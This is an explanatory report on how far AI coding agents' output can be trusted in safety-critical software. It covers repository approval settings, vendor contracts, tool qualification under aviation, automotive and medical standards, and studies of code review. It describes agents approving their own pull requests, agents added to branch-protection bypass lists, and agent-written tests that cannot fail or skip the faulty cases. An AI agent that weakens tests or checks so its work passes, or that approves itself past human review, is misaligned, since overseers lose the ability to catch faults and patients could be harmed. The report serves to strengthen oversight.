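In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. This is the default terminal mode on several smaller plans. It is off by default on Enterprise plans, for customers who connect with an API key, and in unattended runs, so a large manufacturer may not have this protection unless someone turns it on.

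The strongest arrangement in the table requires a check by a person, but it doesn't guarantee that the person looks closely. By default, automated workflows on a Copilot agent's pull request don't run until someone with write access clicks a button, and that person can click it without reading the changes. The pump company also required approval from a second developer, who approved the code with the rounding error in it.

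To test their classification, Farrag and Saber had a second coder redo 25 of the decisions without seeing the original answers, and he agreed on 23. On whether a mechanism forces a check, the two coders matched in 12 of 13 cases, or 92%, compared with about 60% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible, was about (0.92 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60), or 0.81 using unrounded figures. On who performs the check, kappa was 0.75. These figures are rough because there were so few cases, and the 95% interval for the 0.81 runs from 0.44 to 1. Both disagreements concerned Copilot's merge rule, because the archived link had returned an error page and the second coder couldn't find the quoted text. Most of the wider map had only one reader.

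### When the agent does the approving

Clause 1.4 of Cursor's terms makes the user "responsible for evaluating, and bearing all risks associated with" the use of its suggestions. But Cursor also sells an agent that can do the evaluating. According to Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval*, the agent scores each pull request for risk, reads the company's policy files and other AI reviewers' findings, and approves the change if the risk is below a threshold. Cursor warns that this "does not replace a full code review".

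Farrag and Saber see no legal contradiction in a customer delegating a task and still being responsible for it. They object that the agent's approval looks the same in the documented record as the approval of a person who read the code. GitHub's audit log can mark an actor as an AI agent, but it has no field for what the approver assessed.

The pump change was short and passed every test, so it might well have qualified as low-risk. The company could have prevented automatic approval with a policy file in the dosing folder that required human review. The file would have to be named exactly `APPROVAL_POLICY.md`, because Cursor's agent ignores `approval_policy.md`.

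Other companies now offer the same arrangement. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced on 1 September that administrators can let Copilot's approvals count towards the required number. The feature is off by default. Greptile, another code-review product, never automatically approves changes it considers critical, including those to passwords and other secrets, billing, databases and public interfaces. These categories reflect the risks of a web business, and a pump's dose limit could instead fall under "ordinary application or business-logic changes", which Greptile treats as medium risk and can approve if the customer allows it.

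### The missing record of the check

None of the documents Farrag and Saber collected describes a record showing that the user carried out the duty to verify. The available records show that someone approved or merged a change. GitHub's audit log doesn't distinguish an approval from a review that only leaves comments, and it keeps these entries for 180 days. The pull request page normally shows approvals for much longer, so the pump maker could probably still find its reviewer's name two years after the update, but it would not find out whether the reviewer had thought about rounding.

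Farrag and Saber cite Peralta and colleagues (2026), who manually inspected 717 agent-written pull requests from real repositories and found explicit reviewer involvement in only 15.4% of the merged ones. A person can read code without leaving a record, so this figure doesn't show how many merged pull requests went unread.

Since August 2026, GitHub has let developers state a reason when they resolve a comment from Copilot's reviewer (GitHub 2026). This is closer to a record of judgement, but it covers only the points the reviewer raised, so in the pump example Copilot would have had to notice the rounding first.

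The claim that no such record exists deserves some caution. Farrag and Saber made eight other claims that the manuals lacked something, and people who had not made those claims refuted five by finding relevant passages. The first reading had missed Claude Code's merge rule in auto mode, for example. They did not refute the other three, though one needed a significant qualification. Further readings supported the claim about missing records, but it did not go through the same formal re-test.

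The study also covers what vendors publish rather than what teams do, and it leaves out widely used tools such as OpenAI Codex. It includes no case in which a missing record harmed anyone.

### Which repository settings to change

An integrator can't assume a protective setting is already on. Farrag and Saber list 15 mechanisms that force a check, and customers can switch off, leave off or get around 13 of them. Farrag and Saber had to infer the default for nine of the 15 from the instructions, because the vendor didn't state it for every tool concerned.

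The most useful settings are in branch protection, a set of rules that blocks changes to a chosen branch, such as the one holding the main code, until they meet certain conditions. The defaults below are all inferred.

| GitHub setting | Likely default | Effect when on |
|---|---|---|
| Required approvals | Off | Nothing merges without a set number of approvals |
| Approval by someone other than the last pusher | Off | Whoever uploaded the latest version cannot also supply the approval |
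| Dismissal of stale approvals | Off | New changes cancel earlier approvals |
| Code owner review | Off | The people named for a folder must approve changes to it |
| Required status checks | Off | Chosen automated tests must pass first |
| Deployment reviewers | Off; administrators can bypass | Named people must approve before the software goes live |

The setting that dismisses stale approvals is especially important with agents. Suppose a reviewer approves the pump change on Monday and sets it to merge automatically once the tests pass. On Tuesday the agent, which has write access, uploads another version to fix a failing test. Without this setting, Monday's approval still counts and the new version can merge without anyone reading it. Code owner review would have given the pump maker its best chance of catching the error, if the owner of the dosing folder knew the limits for newborns.

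The integrator should then check who can bypass the rules. Branch protection doesn't bind administrators by default, and rulesets, a newer form of it, have a list of people and apps that may bypass them. Farrag and Saber found that vendors sometimes ask for an exemption. If a rule about who may write changes blocks Copilot's agent, GitHub suggests adding the agent to the bypass list. Cursor's merge queue needs permission to push to the branch or bypass its merge restrictions. According to the newsletter Main Branch, until recently anyone with write access could dismiss a review blocking a merge. GitHub now lets a company name the people who may do so.

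A required approval may not come from a person, because a company can allow an agent to give it. For safety-critical code, the simplest answer is to leave agent approvals off. GitHub lets administrators do this for a whole enterprise, or limit Copilot's approvals to certain file paths, so that it could approve changes to the user manual but not to the dosing code.

On Cursor's Team plans, every member can edit the approving agent, whereas on Enterprise plans only administrators can. By default, Cursor reports a successful status check even when the agent finishes without approving a change, unless the customer turns on "Fail Check When Not Approved". A company that requires this check to pass before merging, and takes the green tick as approval, could merge changes the agent had declined to approve.

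A company that wants to try automatic approval can start with a tool such as cubic, whose "shadow" mode shows what it would have approved without approving anything. The developer kurtextrem describes a team that uses Cursor's approvals but requires people to agree in Slack on the approach, though not the code, when the agent can't determine whether new behaviour is intended. That wouldn't have helped with the pump, because everyone had agreed on the approach of accepting limits in milligrams.

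### Which contract terms to negotiate

Standard terms are sometimes negotiable. A version of Anthropic's terms for US government buyers, sold through the reseller Carahsoft, fixes the service-specific terms as they stood when the order began. Under the ordinary terms, Anthropic can change the contract, or end it without giving a reason, on 30 days' notice. Pumps stay in use for years, so a pump manufacturer has good reason to ask for fixed terms, longer notice and continued access to the model version that wrote the pumps' code.

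The manufacturer should also ask for a separate, higher cap on claims involving injury. A provider is unlikely to accept unlimited liability for a general tool whose use it doesn't control, but it might agree to a fixed sum that its insurance covers. A small company may not get even that, and should instead check that its own insurance covers agent-written code. For copyright claims, the manufacturer can ask the provider to drop the exclusion for output combined with other technology, since building a product always involves combining them.

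A manufacturer may find it easier to get access to records from a coding-tool provider than to get money. Microsoft's *GitHub Offerings* states that Copilot normally deletes prompts sent from a code editor once it has produced its suggestions, but retains those sent through the command line. A manufacturer that expects to need its editor prompts in court has to keep its own copies or get the provider to agree to store them and hand them over.

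The manufacturer usually has more bargaining power over its own contractors and component suppliers than over the agent provider. It can require them to disclose any use of coding agents, have a named person approve each change, and work only from business accounts. It can also demand an indemnity for injuries, which the agent provider won't give, although that indemnity is worth only as much as the contractor can pay.

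## What safety standards require before generated code can be used

Contracts leave the customer to check the code, and safety standards set out how much checking is enough. Industry committees write these standards, most of which are voluntary, but regulators accept compliance as evidence of safety. The US and European aviation authorities accept DO-178C for software on aircraft, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises IEC 62304 for medical software.

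The current editions of the main standards predate coding agents. Their two most important principles for agent-written code are that code needs more checking if its failure could do more harm, and that a company may skip checks on a tool's output only if it has evidence that the tool is reliable.

### Checking in proportion to harm

| Standard | Field | Levels, from most lenient to strictest | What determines the level |
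|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Aircraft | E, D, C, B, A | Effect of a failure on the aircraft and the people aboard |
| ISO 26262 | Cars | QM (ordinary quality management), then ASIL A, B, C, D | Severity of injury, how often the situation arises, whether the driver can keep control |
| IEC 62304 | Medical software | Class A, B, C | Worst injury the software could contribute to |
| IEC 61508 | Industrial equipment | SIL 1, 2, 3, 4 | How much risk the safety function has to remove |

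The letters are easy to misread, because Level A is the strictest in aviation and Class A is the most lenient in medicine.

DO-178C sets 26 objectives for Level D software, whose failure would have a minor effect, and 71 for Level A software, whose failure could bring down the aircraft. Someone other than the developer must check 30 of the Level A objectives. At Level C, tests must run every statement in the code, and at Level B they must also take every decision both ways. At Level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own.

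In cars, a fault that could make an electric steering motor turn the wheel by itself at motorway speed would be rated ASIL D, the strictest automotive safety integrity level. The injuries could be fatal, people drive on motorways often, and few drivers could correct the steering in time. If most drivers could keep control, the level would be ASIL C.

IEC 61508 sets numerical limits on dangerous failures. A safety function that runs continuously at safety integrity level (SIL) 4 must average fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. No practical amount of testing could demonstrate this for software, so the standard instead recommends development and checking methods for each level.

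### Classifying the pump change

The infusion pump falls under IEC 62304. Class A software cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, Class B software could contribute to a non-serious injury, and Class C software could contribute to a serious injury or death (Chen, 2026, *IEC 62304 Edition 2*). The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, notes that whoever assigns the class has to assume that the software will fail. The pump maker therefore can't use the capping routine's years of working correctly to justify a lower class. The routine belongs in Class C because a premature baby can receive a dangerous overdose if it fails.

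A safeguard outside the software, such as a separate hardware limiter, could justify a lower class. A nurse's check of the rate would be a weak justification, since the cap is there to catch nurses' mistakes. The agent rewrote only a few lines, but Class C rules apply to any change to Class C software, whatever its size.

Those rules require a detailed design for each unit of code and, where relevant, a check of its behavior at boundary conditions, the values at the edge of its normal range. The pump's design document should have stated that limits round down, and the tests should have included very low limits and limits between two motor steps. Whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code, the standard already required the kind of test that would have caught the error.

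### What tool qualification involves

A development tool can contribute to an accident by putting an error into the product or by failing to reveal one. Tool qualification is the evidence a standard asks for before a company may rely on a tool's output without fully checking it. The details vary, but the work usually goes like this:

1. The company records which tool it will use, in which version, with which settings and for what task.
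2. It works out how a fault in the tool could add an error to the product or hide one.
3. It lists the later checks that would catch the error.
4. From these answers and the product's safety level, it determines how much evidence it needs.
5. It gathers that evidence, for instance by testing the tool against its specification or assessing how the vendor developed it.
6. It freezes the version and settings, and repeats the assessment if they or the task change.

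ISO 26262 turns steps 2 and 3 into ratings for tool impact (TI) and tool error detection (TD), which together give a tool confidence level (TCL). The higher the TCL, the more evidence the company needs.

| | TD1: high confidence of preventing or catching an error | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: anything less |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1:** the tool cannot add or hide an error | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
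| **TI2:** the tool could add or hide an error | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At TCL2 and TCL3, the ASIL determines which kinds of evidence the standard favours.

### The same steering code, checked two ways

Suppose a coding agent rewrites the routine that limits how hard the steering motor can turn the wheel. The routine is rated ASIL D. A mistake by the agent could go directly into the car's software, so the tool impact is TI2.

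If the developer reads the new code quickly, runs some tests that the agent wrote and merges it, nobody can have much confidence that these checks would expose a wrong limit. The rating is then TD3, which gives TCL3. For an ASIL D product at TCL3, ISO 26262 highly recommends validating the tool or using one developed under a safety standard, and gives less weight to the tool's track record. The car maker would have to show that the agent reliably writes correct steering code, which it has no practical way to do.

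In the other version, the team plans its checks before the agent starts. An engineer who had no part in the agent's session derives tests from the steering requirements, using torque values just below, at and just above the limit. A static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, looks for dangerous constructs. Another engineer reviews every line against the design, and the team repeats the tests on the car's own hardware. The tool impact is still TI2, but the team can now argue for TD1, which gives TCL1 and means the agent needs no qualification.

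The confidence level describes a particular use of a tool, so the agent and even the code could be identical in both cases. A vendor's certificate is therefore valid only for the use it describes. In the second case, the team also relies on the analyser and the test runner, so it has to assess those too. ISO 26262 gives no percentage for "high confidence", so the team and its safety assessor may disagree about what qualifies.

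### How the aviation rules differ

DO-178C requires a tool to be qualified when it replaces, reduces or automates one of the standard's processes and nobody verifies its output. The companion document, DO-330, describes the work required at each of five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. A tool's level depends on the level of the software it is used on and on which of three criteria the tool meets.

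| Software level | Criterion 1: output becomes part of the aircraft's software | Criterion 2: automates a check, and its result also justifies dropping other work | Criterion 3: could only fail to detect an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

An agent that writes Level A code meets criterion 1 and needs TQL-1 if its output isn't fully verified. Its developer would have to produce requirements, a design and test evidence for the agent itself, nearly as thoroughly as for Level A flight software. An AI reviewer that only replaces a human code review would fall under criterion 3, which requires TQL-5. At that level, the aircraft company can mostly test the tool from the outside, against a statement of what it should do. If the company also used the AI's review to justify dropping some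 tests, criterion 2 would apply.

IEC 61508 has a simpler classification. A coding agent would fall into class T3, which covers tools whose output contributes to the running program. The company needs documents that clearly define the tool's behaviour, and evidence that the tool conforms to them. Without that evidence, it needs effective measures against failures the tool could cause. IEC 62304 has no comparable scheme, but medical quality rules require a company to validate the software it uses in its quality system, with effort in proportion to risk.

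### Why a general-purpose model is hard to qualify

The most obvious difficulty is that a language model's output varies. DO-178C's predecessor, DO-178B, allowed qualification only for tools that give the same output for the same input in the same environment. A hosted language model may not do this even with random sampling turned off, partly because servers process requests in batches that vary. A company could solve this by running a fixed model on its own machines, but it would gain little, because a developer who rewords the task slightly may still get different code, and consistent output can still be wrong.

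Version changes make qualification expensive, because the company has to reassess the tool after an update, and a provider may replace its model several times during one car or aircraft programme. The company can avoid reassessment by staying on an old version, but it then misses the improvements.

The hardest problem is that a coding agent has no complete specification. A compiler's developer can test it against the definition of the programming language, which gives the meaning of each construct. A coding agent takes any instruction in English, along with whatever it finds in the repository. No document defines the correct output for "let hospitals enter limits in milligrams", so a tester has no complete reference to check the output against. Better models make fewer errors, but they don't provide that reference.

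In a September 2025 talk, *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, Seres called DO-330 qualification "currently not feasible for LLMs". He works for Astra Labs, which sells an AI product for checking engineering documents, so he had no commercial reason to exaggerate the difficulty. He proposed treating the model as an unqualified tool, tracing all its output, and tracking whether someone has reviewed it.

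### Verifying everything instead

Most companies that want to use an agent on safety-critical code will probably verify all of its output to the level the product requires, without assuming that the agent is reliable. DO-178C and ISO 26262 both allow this.

A good argument for it is that no safety standard qualifies human programmers either. The standards rely on later checks to find programmers' mistakes. The consultancy Innolitics applies this reasoning to medical software. Its *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026) argues that compliance depends on the evidence about the code, whoever wrote it, and recommends separate checks on the inputs and outputs of AI-written code. In the pump, such a check could multiply the final rate by the drug's concentration. For the newborn's drug, the result would be 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 milligrams an hour, which exceeds the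 limit of 0.08, so the check would keep the pump from running.

But the argument depends on the checks being independent of the agent, and a company can lose that independence without noticing.

Tests are the most likely place for this. Seres describes a generated test for a routine that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test gets its "expected" answer by calling the same routine, so it can never fail. The agent's tests for the pump had a subtler fault. They could fail, but they used only limits that needed no rounding.

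Measuring how much of the code the tests run doesn't solve this. Suppose the capping routine calculates the limit and then makes one decision, whether the requested rate is above it. With a limit of 5.0 millilitres an hour, a tester could request 4.0 and then 6.0. Together, those two tests run every line and produce both outcomes of the decision, which satisfies even the Level A coverage rule for this routine, but both pass despite the faulty rounding.

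Checking fails more completely if the agent also writes the requirements. Suppose the original requirement is that a pump never exceed a drug's maximum dose rate, and the agent adds a detailed requirement to round dose-rate limits to the nearest step. Rounding up can then set a limit above the maximum. The code meets the new requirement, the tests confirm it, and every link in the records is accurate, so only someone who compares the two requirements will find the conflict. Engineers are already automating the writing of requirements. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026) describes language models that generate both high-level and detailed requirements for DO-178C software. A person therefore needs to check the requirements against the hazard analysis before anyone uses them to judge the code.

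Using a second AI to check the first may not restore independence. Zinovyeva and colleagues warn that a generator and a checker from the same model family may both miss the same defect. The standards are also unclear about whether an engineer who instructs an agent can independently verify its code. DO-178C generally treats verification as independent if someone other than the developer does it. The engineer didn't type the code, but she chose the task and probably shares the assumptions behind the code. A cautious reading treats her as the developer and requires someone else to verify the code.

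A formal proof shows mathematically that code meets a stated property. It can be stronger evidence than tests, but it too depends on someone stating the right property.

### What regulators and standards bodies have said

Most official work on AI and safety concerns AI inside the product, such as a model that reads scans. DIN's draft standard *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) is one example. Much less of this work covers AI-written code that runs as ordinary software.

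The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (February 2026) is non-binding guidance that covers AI tools used to make devices or run the quality system. It expressly excludes the verification of a device's own software, so it would apply to an AI tool that sorts complaints about the pump, but not to the pump's capping routine. For device software, the FDA refers companies to its older guidance on software validation. There is no known FDA guidance specifically on device code written by AI.

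In one of the February examples, a system orders materials for a factory, and a qualified person checks them before use. The FDA doesn't class this as a high process risk, because the person should catch a mix-up. If the system also does the checking, the FDA classes the risk as high. The same reasoning would support stricter treatment of an agent that approves its own code, though the FDA hasn't extended it that far.

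According to Innolitics, the FDA decides whether to clear a device by reviewing documents and test evidence that describe its code, without seeing the code itself. If so, the device's manufacturer can't expect the FDA's review to catch a rounding error that its own tests missed.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has come closest to a direct answer. In a September conference paper, EASA (2026) wrote that AI tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". If a company relies on unverified output in safety-related work, the tool should be qualified in proportion to the risk. This supports verifying all output, but it describes an approach to AI tools in general and sets no special rule for code.

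EASA may provide more detail. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as a strand of the agency's work for 2024 to 2027. EASA (2026) also took comments until 12 August on Proposed Issue 03 of its *Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, which extends its guidance to additional AI techniques and more advanced automation.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no known rule for AI-written aircraft software. Its notice *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) applied to the agency's own employees and contractors, so it neither permits nor prohibits manufacturers' use of AI-written code. The notice had a cancellation date of 23 March 2026. *BWB and AI*, an article about aircraft design by the aviation consultancy JDA Solutions, finds no FAA rule or advisory circular for AI-based design. It predicts that the FAA will hold AI output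 to the existing safety requirements. That is a reasonable prediction for code as well, but the FAA has not said so.

The second edition of IEC 62304 is still a draft, although some guides describe it as nearly in force and Chen expected publication by August 2026. The Johner Institute reported in July that the committee had received almost 1,500 comments on its first draft and was preparing a second. A final draft is unlikely before 2028, and publication may not come until 2029.

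The draft would replace the three classes with two levels of rigour. According to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), software that implements a safeguard against a risk would go into the stricter Level II, so the capping routine would go there too. The draft covers AI only in an annex, which is about health software that contains AI and adds no mandatory requirements. The pump maker should keep working to the current edition.

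ISO and IEC's joint technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), covers the use of AI to develop safety functions, but as a technical report it sets no requirements. The follow-up, ISO 22440, could be more useful to an integrator. Its draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems. The slides also list ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard planned for the end of 2026, but it covers AI inside aeronautical products.

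### Coding rules and MISRA

Many car makers and aircraft suppliers also require code to follow the MISRA guidelines, which restrict C and C++ to safer constructions. The rules concern the text of the code, so a company can apply them whether a person or an agent wrote it.

An appendix to MISRA C adjusts some rules for automatically generated code. It was written for conventional generators, which turn a design diagram into code by fixed steps. An agent's code is closer to a programmer's, because people will have to read and maintain it, so it is safer to apply the full rules for handwritten code.

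Early chatbots did badly at complying with MISRA. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Umer, 2025) compares C++ programs from five free chatbots that were asked for full compliance. The programs calculated checksums, which reveal whether data has changed in transit, and were 52 to 69 lines long. A static analyser found between 13 and 67 violations in each. DeepSeek's program had the fewest, but it didn't compile. The experiment used one prompt and older models such as GPT-4o, so it is a poor guide to current agents.

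Code with few MISRA violations can still be unsafe. The pump's faulty routine could follow every MISRA rule, because the rules allow rounding to the nearest step.

### The AUMOVIO pilot

In a trial by Amazon Web Services and AUMOVIO, published in October 2026, Zinovyeva and colleagues built an assistant to test a way of giving developers more control over when code is checked. It could generate code from a description and its linked requirements, edit existing code, or verify code against a set of rules. Coding agents usually decide for themselves when to run a check, but the researchers also let developers run `verify` directly on any code because they thought a model was poorly placed to judge whether its own work needed checking.

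AUMOVIO's engineers helped choose the rules, 94 for C and 137 for C++, drawing on MISRA and AUTOSAR, a set of standards for car software. The checkers search the code's text for patterns and can't follow a value through the program, so the researchers left out any rule that required this. They advise companies to use established analysis tools in production.

The nine developers, all volunteers, completed a survey at the end of the trial. The paper's headline finding is that `verify` was the most-used function, with four votes against three each for generating and editing. Respondents could choose more than one. The researchers advise readers to trust only large gaps, and this gap is a single vote. Developers also ran `verify` on code that people had written, which is more informative because it suggests that they found the checker useful in its own right.

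Six of the eight developers who compared the two ways of adapting the model preferred putting the company's rules and context in the prompt to training the model further on the company's code. Speed seems to have influenced them, since the prompted models hosted by Amazon answered in about 15 to 29 seconds, while the specially trained ones took 85 to 94. Their preference may therefore have had little to do with the quality of the code.

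The developers remained cautious about the output. Only one of the nine said that it always followed the rules, and five said that it did most of the time.

The laboratory comparison needs similar caution. The researchers scored the models' code against the same rules they had given the models in full, which partly explains the good results for C. For C++, where the rules depended more on AUMOVIO's own conventions, the company's existing code averaged 0.84 coding violations per function, against 1.25 for the best AI configuration. The extra precautions that improved the C scores also add branches, and in a car each added branch takes up memory and makes it harder to show that the code will finish in time.

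The pilot can't show whether the assistant made the software safer. The researchers did not measure how many defects `verify` caught or missed, and they had no usage logs, only the developers' own accounts of how they used the assistant. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because the code, rules and checkers are confidential.

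## What human review catches, and what happens as volume grows

When a company decides to verify everything an agent writes, the first check is usually a colleague reading the code. Reviewers were an imperfect safeguard long before agents wrote code. Bacchelli and Bird (2013) found that review comments at Microsoft were more often about improving the code than about defects. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) cites an older analysis in which 77% of the issues reviewers found concerned maintainability, such as poor documentation, and 23% concerned what the code did.

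Review still seems to matter. McIntosh and colleagues (2014) studied three open-source projects and found more defects after release in components whose reviews had little participation. The finding is a correlation, but Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, treat it as a good reason to watch how much attention reviewers give.

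The reviewer of the pump change fits the older pattern. She noticed that the code was short and well commented but missed the rounding.

### A company that set out to double its output

The most detailed account of how AI agents affect code review comes from a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked each engineer to use AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

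To estimate AI's effect on output, they compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after the developer started using AI. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same, so that a busy season wouldn't look like an effect of AI. This is called a staggered difference-in-differences design, because people start at different times. By the stricter of two estimates, AI had multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5 by April 2026. Actual output per developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times the earlier level, and the data aren't enough to determine how much of the remaining increase was due to AI.

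The review figures track one company as its use of AI grew. There was no comparison group, so other factors could have contributed to the results.

The company's pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so there were about 2.1 times as many pull requests per reviewer. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the number of lines per reviewer probably rose by more than that.

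The company coped mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at around half.

These percentages hide how much the totals changed. For every 100 pull requests at the start there were 310 at the end, which the rounded shares divide roughly like this:

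| Human review | Before, out of 100 | After, out of 310 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

With 1.5 times as many reviewers, commented reviews per reviewer rose only from 39 to 43 (65 ÷ 1.5), while silent approvals per reviewer nearly doubled, from 50 to 97 (146 ÷ 1.5). He et al. also found that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for commented reviews. Almost all of the extra code went through with a silent approval or no human review, though a silent approval may still follow a careful reading.

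Reviewers were at least as strict with AI-written code as with other code. After the target was set, pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. The volume of AI-written code was the problem, because it used up reviewers' attention that human-written code also needed.

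### Why few reverts are little comfort

A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change broke something. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, though they should have become more common if thinner review had let many more faults through. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, but they warn that these measures miss incidents and long-term maintenance problems.

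We can infer very little about the pump from this result, because a revert happens only after someone notices a fault. On a customer-support platform, users may find a broken button within hours. The pump's fault appears only when a drug's limit falls between two motor steps and rounds up, and it does harm only when someone also enters too high a rate. Months could pass before both happen, and staff might then blame the baby's illness for the harm.

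The revert rate can also hide an increase in rare faults. The company averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month. Suppose 2% of them, or 140 a month, were reverts, and weaker review tripled the rate of very severe faults from 1 to 3 in 10,000 changes. Even if someone caught and reverted every one, the monthly total would rise by only 1.4, while chance alone would move a count of 140 up or down by about 12. The revert rate therefore wouldn't show the increase, though a device maker would consider it a disaster.

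### Whether other projects show the same decline

The evidence from public repositories is more mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025 more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, the usual rate for human-written pull requests. On this measure, developers became more careful as they got used to agents.

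In 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had given the agent its task. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if the developer who assigned the task counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. For safety-critical software, the cautious choice is not to count that developer.

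In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 40,214 pull requests. Of the changes that were merged, submitters merged 77.5% of the agent-written ones themselves, compared with 57.6% of the human-written ones. The researchers suggest that projects require approval from a third party.

Bodkin and colleagues studied 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use received a formal human review in both early 2024 and mid-2026. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use, but this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor.

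An invented example shows how that can happen. Nine developers submit ten AI-written pull requests each, and colleagues review 80% of them. A tenth developer submits 210, of which colleagues review 60%. Pooling all 300 gives a review rate of (72 + 126) ÷ 300, or 66%. Averaging the ten developers' own rates gives 78%. The 78% figure better describes how a typical developer's work is treated, but the 66% figure matters more to an integrator, because the product contains all the code, including whatever its most prolific contributor merged without review.

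The comparison is also less precise because developers can use AI without leaving a trace. By the end of the period, the researchers could detect AI use in only 17% of pull requests, so the "non-AI" group surely included some AI-written code.

By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on pull requests with detectable AI use and to 46% on the rest. The median regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code, so the same number of comments would give a rate of about 35% of the early-2024 level. As at the customer-support company, human attention may have stayed about level while the code grew.

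*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, with 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects. Each project moved through three eras: human review, review with language models that comment on changes, and review with agents that can also open other files and run tools. Projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually initially took 8.5 days per thousand lines of code and were 2.5 days faster in the agent era. Those that moved quickly to agents started at 10.4 days and became 4.5 days faster. A third group that had relied heavily on the earlier language models showed no significant change in speed.

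According to the paper, faster decisions did not come with better reviews. However, its measure of quality was "smells", or signs of a poor process, such as a missing description or a change of more than 500 lines, and not defects. Most of the difference between human-only and AI-assisted reviews came from one smell, which appears when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. It affected 16% of human-only reviews and 53% of those involving agents. A project that uses one AI reviewer for every pull request will trigger it almost automatically, so I would not read much into the increase.

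More worryingly, agents took over the inspection in 75% to 95% of cases in the two fastest patterns, where an agent opened the review or several agents took part. In those cases, a person then added one short comment. On one bug fix the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project merged the fix.

### How many faults a reviewer finds

None of these studies shows how many faults reviewers missed, because nobody knew how many there were. An experimenter can measure the misses by planting faults and counting how many the reviewers report.

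Tufano and colleagues had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs containing 48 planted issues. The developers started some reviews from scratch and others from a review by ChatGPT. For a third group of reviews, the researchers supplied a review that identified every planted issue and told the developers that an AI had produced it.

In the median review, developers found half of the planted issues, with or without ChatGPT's help. With ChatGPT, they found more minor issues but no additional serious ones. They kept 89% of the issues it flagged and mostly looked at the places it had flagged. Even the complete review saved them no time, since they still had to check each comment against the code.

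That behaviour resembles automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and search less carefully for what it has missed. An AI reviewer that commented on a variable name in the pump's routine could distract a person from the rounding two lines below. In a company survey reported in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), one respondent worried that reviewers would assume "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it".

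In a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Putting a reviewer's name on an approval might have the same effect, though perhaps less so when the same person signs many in a day. At the startup described in *Who Approved This?* (2026), engineers gave a median of 6.5 approvals on each day they approved anything. If they had two hours a day for review, that would be about 18 minutes per approval. Some still read closely. One engineer ran a new test five times and saw it fail three times, although the automated checks had passed.

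In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used eye-tracking to record where 32 practitioners looked while reviewing four short Python files. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at complex code when it was labelled as AI-written, but the length of their eye movements, a rough measure of thoroughness, hardly changed. The researchers had planted faults in the files but did not measure whether anyone found them.

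There is little evidence on agent-written code. People wrote the code in both experiments, and the ChatGPT reviews came from GPT-4. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes newer AI reviewers that can inspect the rest of a repository and run development tools. Most of the planted issues concerned maintainability, so "half" is a poor estimate of how often a reviewer would catch a dosing error.

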